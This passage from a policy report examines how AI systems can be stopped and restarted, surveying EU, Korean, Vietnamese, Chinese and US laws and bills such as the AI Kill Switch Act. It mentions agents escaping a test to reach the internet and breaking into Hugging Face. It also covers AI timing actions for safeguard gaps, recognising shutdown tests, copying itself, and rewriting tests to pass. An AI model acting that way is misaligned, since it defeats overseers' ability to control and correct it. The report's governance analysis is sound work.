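Restarting should require a separate decision. Under the European Union's regulation, an emergency stop remains in force until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it permits a restart but does not cause one. A pause that ends automatically after an hour would not meet this standard. After a serious fault, as in the 737 MAX grounding, a restart should also depend on evidence of a repair. That evidence has to show that the repair addressed the cause of the danger, since OpenAI's agents found another route to the internet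 one day after the company fixed the known flaws and resumed testing.

The regulation also requires remote-controlled machinery to stop if it receives no validation signal within a specified time, and bars autonomous mobile machinery from operating when its supervisory function is inactive. An operator could apply the same rules to an agent by giving it short-lived credentials and renewing them only while monitoring works.

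### Where the comparison breaks down

None of these machines can anticipate being stopped and plan around it. A train or a chemical reaction resists stopping only through physics, such as the train's momentum. Perez notes that managers and engineers devised the scheme that let Volkswagen's diesel cars cheat emissions tests. A sufficiently capable AI system could devise such a scheme itself.

The usual case for layers of protection is weaker against an AI system that can choose when to act. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each out of service 1% of the time. All three would be out together for one-millionth of the time, or about 30 seconds a year. A random fault would almost never happen during those seconds, but an AI system that knew the maintenance schedule could wait for them.

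Shutdown tests are also less informative for AI systems. Engineers can test a shutdown valve by triggering it, but a language model might recognise the test and behave differently. Unlike a chemical reactor, an AI system may also copy itself elsewhere. Feldgoise and colleagues note that stopping an escaped agent may require several broad measures at once.

How much these differences matter depends on the system. Perez treats the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence that strategic resistance to a stop now occurs outside the laboratory, but the agents seem to have been trying mainly to understand their test's scorer. An agent with narrow permissions and no way to alter its controls is still much like an ordinary machine, and the older methods should work well on it. Those methods would still need to be good, because even a system with no model of its operators can overpower them, as MCAS did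 with its pilots.

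## Law and institutions: who may order a stop, on what evidence

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX because American law gives the agency authority over the airlines that fly the plane. Few laws give anyone similar authority over an AI system. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' safety policies, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Three of the seven apply to a system that is already running: the European Union's AI Act, a Korean law on information services and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other four allow or require someone to suspend a service, revoke a licence or end a violation.

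The total of forty makes such rules look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would leave seven instruments out of 28. Several others are voluntary, so they could not bind anyone.

### Stopping powers already in law

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a *high-risk* system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The supplier must build in this function, but the Act does not define a safe state. Article 26(5) requires an organisation using the system to suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority may operate the stop function. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties, so neither article will apply before December 2027.

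Public authorities in the EU control whether an AI system may be on the market. If a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, the national authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. A recall can include disabling a system already in use. The authority sets the deadline, which can be up to 15 working days, or about three weeks. An agent that sends one email a second would send about 1.8 million in that time.

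The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the wholesale firm's agent. Under Article 93(1)(c), it can require the model's provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to require developers, providers and users to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Recipients must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to activate a function it never built. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across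 central government and no dedicated body organises its use. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

Perez considers Vietnam's the national law that allocates responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. If a system was running before the law took effect, the authorities can request its suspension over a risk of serious harm, even without an incident.

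China's rules mainly cover content and consumer services. Under its 2026 rules on human-like chatbots, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records.

No American AI law gives officials a general power to stop a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but neither lets an official halt the model. The closest American provision is a California labelling rule that requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. The Commerce Department used export controls when it acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

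According to Perez, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model's development or release, but none commits the company to being able to halt a model already in use.

### The proposals in the United States

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of certain large models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown would have meant stopping a model's training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would use this power, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability.

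#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is more detailed. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would cover an AI system if it was developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company operating it offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could exempt a company's newest model, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. The homeland security secretary could close this gap by updating the definitions by rule, which the bill allows.

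Each covered company would have to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from processing requests;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

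The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system's unintended conduct causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
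- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

An order would then proceed as follows:

1. The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and orders action proportionate to the incident.
2. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It preserves the model's weights and operating records, notifies users where it can, and confirms to the secretary that it has complied.
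3. Officials check compliance through audits, operating data or inspections.
4. The company may petition the secretary within 48 hours, but the order stays in force. If the secretary does not decide within five days, the petition fails.
5. The company may ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, up to 60 days after the secretary issued it.

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The $20 million maximum is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, but about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion, which might still profit by continuing to run the model. The secretary could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene.

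An exemption for technical defects could weaken the duty to keep a working switch. A defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency might escape a penalty by repairing it afterwards.

#### What would trigger an order

Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power to stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, allowing an order only after a covered incident has happened. Some covered incidents are early warnings, such as a system hiding its actions from a monitor, but officials could not issue an order merely because they expected a catastrophe.

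The definition of a loss-of-control scenario, however, is very broad. A coding agent that rewrites a test to make its work pass is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, so a minor fault could qualify. The proportionality requirement would then be the main limit on what the secretary could order.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Anadolu Agency notes that the bill's emergency provisions generally cover behaviour outside structured testing, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. Officials could argue that the test no longer counted as red-teaming once the agents had reached the internet, because the bill's definition requires red-teaming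 to take place "in a controlled environment". But the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define.

#### Where the bills stand

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may improve then. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and that Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership, but they say it is unclear what form AI legislation will take.

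Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. The objection blocked the unanimous consent request, but the Senate could still take up the bill under its regular procedures.

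The FRONTIER Act, a House bill also introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could act before any harm occurred, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident. But the power is aimed at development, so it might not apply to an agent that a customer was already running.

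### Who would carry out the order

These laws and bills differ in who decides on a stop, but nearly all of them rely on a company to carry it out.

| Law or bill | Who decides | Who carries out the stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The organisation using the system | The same organisation | Duties postponed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission | The model's provider | In force |
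| Korea's emergency shutdown | The head of any central agency | The developer, provider or user | In force |
| Vietnam's AI law | The company or a state agency | The developer or provider | In force |
| SB 1047 | The developer | The developer, or the operator of a computing cluster | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | The company operating the system | In committee |
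| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company | Fast-track request blocked |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | The developer | Introduced |

As Anadolu Agency explains, the AI Kill Switch Act would not give officials direct access to a developer's servers. A penalty gives an unwilling company a reason to comply, but it cannot help a company that has lost control of its system.

Perez's list of places where someone could halt a running agent resembles the intervention levels described earlier. No instrument in his survey covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, and none provides for a coordinated halt at several places at once. If a government ordered the developer to cut off the wholesale firm's agent, the agent's program could still carry out instructions it had already received, and nobody would have a duty to stop it.

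### How much evidence should justify a stop

A simple rule is to stop a system when the expected harm from letting it run exceeds the cost of stopping it. If *p* is the probability of harm, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of the stop, the rule is

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the harm would cause a loss of 1,000 and stopping the system would cause a loss of 50. The threshold for ordering a stop is then a 5% probability of harm (50/1,000). If the stop had only an even chance of preventing the harm, the threshold would double to 10%.

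This rule assumes a choice between stopping now and never stopping. Often an operator can investigate first. Suppose an hour's investigation would show for certain whether the danger is real, and that a real danger would cause a fraction *d* of the loss during that hour. Stopping now costs 50. Investigating first costs nothing extra if the alarm is false, and 1,000*d* + 50 if it is real, because the operator then suffers an hour of harm and still has to stop the system. Stopping now is better if

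*p* > 50/(1,000*d* + 50)

If a tenth of the loss would occur during the hour, the threshold is 33%, so the operator should usually investigate first. If half would occur, the threshold falls to 9%. If all of it would occur, the investigation would end too late to prevent any of the loss, and the original threshold of 5% applies. The 5% threshold also applies if the system could copy itself out of reach within the hour, even if the harm came much later.

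A reversible stop requires less evidence than a full stop. Suppose the operator can pause the system during the investigation at a cost of 5, and restart it if the alarm is false. If a tenth of the loss is at stake in that hour, pausing is better than letting the system run whenever *p* is above 5/105, or about 4.8%. An operator who would order a full stop only when *p* reached a third should therefore order a pause at a much lower probability.

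Deleting a system needs a separate justification from shutting it down. Once the system is off, deletion prevents only the harm that might follow if someone restarted or stole it. If the chance of that harm is 1% and the loss would be 1,000 units, deletion prevents an expected loss of 10 units, which would not justify destroying a model worth 500.

The rule is least helpful for catastrophes. With a loss of 1,000,000 and a stopping cost of 50, the threshold is 0.005%, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely. An official could justify almost any stop by assuming a large enough loss. This gives legislators a reason to define triggers as observable events, as the AI Kill Switch Act does, even though any list will miss some dangers and include some harmless faults.

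### Who should hold the power

People who apply the same rule, stopping a system once the expected loss reaches the cost of stopping, may reach different decisions because they bear different costs. Suppose stopping would cost 50 and a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, so the threshold for society as a whole is a 5% probability of harm. A developer who would bear the full cost of stopping but only 200 of the loss would wait until the probability reached 25%. An official who would take the blame for the whole loss but feel only 10 of the cost of stopping would act at 1%.

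**The developer** knows the system best and can usually act fastest. But it loses revenue when it stops a system, and its staff may underestimate a warning, as OpenAI's responders did on 27 June. The AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision entirely to the developer. This would protect the company from political pressure, but it would not make an unwilling company stop its system.

A regulator is better placed to consider harm to outsiders, but it depends on the developer for information. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. An AI agent could do a great deal of damage before officials knew they had grounds to order a stop.

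A court can hear both sides and is less exposed to political pressure. But it usually needs someone else to bring a case and provide the evidence, so it is more useful for reviewing or enforcing an emergency order than for noticing a danger.

Requiring several parties to agree protects against misuse but can delay a stop, as the example with three keyholders showed. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the homeland security secretary to consult two other officials but does not require their consent. The EU divides the power to halt among four actors, three of them private, and connects them mainly by requiring them to notify one another. According to Perez, a single authority with power over every part of an agent would have to coordinate and verify each step itself, but dividing the power among agencies would make coordination even harder.

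Legislators could ease this trade-off by requiring less agreement for a short pause than for a long one. For example, either the developer or the regulator could impose a 24-hour pause, but extending it against the other's wishes would require a judge's approval. The system would then stop quickly if either party saw a danger, and a mistaken or abusive order would lapse within a day unless a judge extended it.

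**An international body** could help when one country's order leaves a system running elsewhere. The EU does this in a limited way. If the Commission finds that a member state was justified in acting against a non-compliant system, every other member state must also take restrictive measures. If the system complies with the AI Act but is still dangerous, the Commission can only decide whether the national measure was justified and propose others. Countries outside the EU have no such duty. A global body would probably have to ask governments to order companies to act, so a refusal by either could prevent the stop.

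### Objections to a government shutdown power

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that current proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. A government in a dispute with a developer over a contract or its model's answers to users could exploit that uncertainty by describing an ordinary fault as a loss of control. Nobody has shown that the June 2026 directive involved such abuse, but outsiders cannot rule it out without the government's evidence.

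The AI Kill Switch Act's proportionality requirements, appeal procedure and audits only partly answer the objection. An order would remain in force during an appeal, and the secretary could reject a petition by not replying. The audits would check whether the company had obeyed the order, not whether the order was justified. The secretary would have to explain the decision in a report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and exempts the company's non-public information from disclosure laws. The appeals court would be the main independent check, but a company could lose many customers before the court ruled.

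Keeping a stop order in force during an appeal is reasonable if the danger is real, because a company could otherwise keep a dangerous system running simply by filing a petition. An automatic expiry date would limit the damage from a bad order without creating that loophole.

#### Services that depend on the system

A shutdown may harm people who had nothing to do with the danger. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the question of whether businesses that rely on a model could keep operating. The AI Kill Switch Act's high cost and revenue thresholds would exempt most specialised software, but they would not protect a hospital whose software runs on a covered company's model.

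Lieu and Moran propose a graduated response. The secretary could order a company to block one account or disable one ability, and the bill also allows for moving dependent services to an earlier version of the model. Switching versions would help only if the earlier one lacked the fault and customers had tested their software with it. The wholesale firm's agent might send even more wrong prices on the older model.

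#### A false sense of safety

A legal requirement could also lead people to overestimate how well a stop would work. The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain shutdown capabilities but does not expressly require them to rehearse a shutdown. OpenAI had every capability on the bill's list in July 2026, but its first attempt to shut down its research model missed a running version. A company's switch would also not stop copies of a model that other people run on their own computers.

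Lieu argues that companies should have kill switches and that the government needs clear authority to use them against rogue models. Without such a law, companies can still face government orders, as the June directive showed. A statute with defined triggers and court review would protect companies more than an unpublished order under export law does. But the AI Kill Switch Act would not secure this protection by itself, because the government could still use its export-law powers instead.

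### Verifying orders and paying for mistakes

Someone impersonating the Department of Homeland Security might be able to shut down a model that thousands of businesses use. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no procedure for confirming that an order is genuine, and the threat of a $20 million daily penalty gives staff a reason to comply before checking.

The department could sign its orders digitally, like the stop orders in the coding tests, and the company could confirm each order by calling a number it already had on file. Permission to restart would need the same checks, because a forged permission could put a dangerous system back into service.

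Perez argues that the idea of a kill switch obscures who is responsible when a stop fails, comes too late or is wrongful. The AI Kill Switch Act provides no compensation to a company or its customers if an order was mistaken. It also does not expressly protect a company that breaks its contracts by stopping a system on its own initiative.

Liability affects when people are willing to stop a system. If stopping cost a developer 50 and it also had to pay its customers 30, its total cost would be 80. Even a developer that took the full loss of 1,000 into account would then wait until the probability of harm reached 8%. Complete immunity would remove that delay, but also a reason to avoid careless stops. A law could instead protect companies that had reasonable grounds for stopping, and require the government to pay for losses from orders that a court later found unjustified. Officials would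 then have to consider more of the cost of stopping, although fear of large payments might make them hesitate in a real emergency.

### Conditions for restarting

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. Perez found no instrument in his survey that fully specifies when operation may resume. The PAUSE Act, a failed California bill, was one of the few proposals to include a restart condition. It would have required a companion chatbot to stop replying after a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case and decided what to do.

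The rule for stopping also suggests that an operator should restart a system when the expected harm from running it falls below the loss from keeping it off. If a repair cuts the probability of harm from 10% to 2%, the expected harm falls from 100 to 20, which is less than a loss of 50 from keeping the system off. It is difficult to know whether the repair has had this effect. Anthropic's staged return in June 2026 reduced the amount at risk while the company gathered evidence, because any remaining fault would at first have affected only a few trusted partners.

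Preserving evidence matters for the same reason. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to save the model's weights and operating records, which investigators would need to find the cause. Perez notes that a sudden power cut could destroy or corrupt such records, so an abrupt stop may make it harder to decide later whether a restart is safe.

### Perez's two-layer proposal

Perez proposes a law with two layers. The first, *risk reduction*, is meant to ensure that people can stop a dangerous system. It has three parts:

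- a duty to maintain the capacity to stop at each place where someone can halt an agent;
- emergency authority to order a stop at the level of infrastructure;
- enforceable access, for regulators and independent evaluators, to the evidence on which a stop must rest.

These duties would close several gaps in current law. If a developer were unwilling to stop a system, the government could turn to a cloud provider or data-centre operator that already had a working way to halt the machines. The government would still depend on a company's cooperation, but not on the company with the most to lose. Access to evidence would also make the regulator less reliant on the developer's own reports. The proposal would need clear rules about which company acts first, because two companies that each stopped part of a system without consulting the other could leave tasks half finished or destroy records.

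The second layer, *adaptation*, applies when the stop itself fails. Perez argues that lawmakers should treat failures in complex, tightly connected systems as normal, so he recommends redundancy and fallbacks that do not depend on AI. For example, a hospital might maintain and practise a way to schedule operations without its AI system. Such a fallback limits the harm if nobody can stop the system and makes people more willing to attempt a stop. If it cut the losses caused by a shutdown from 50 to 20, a stop would be justified at a 2% chance of harm instead of 5%.
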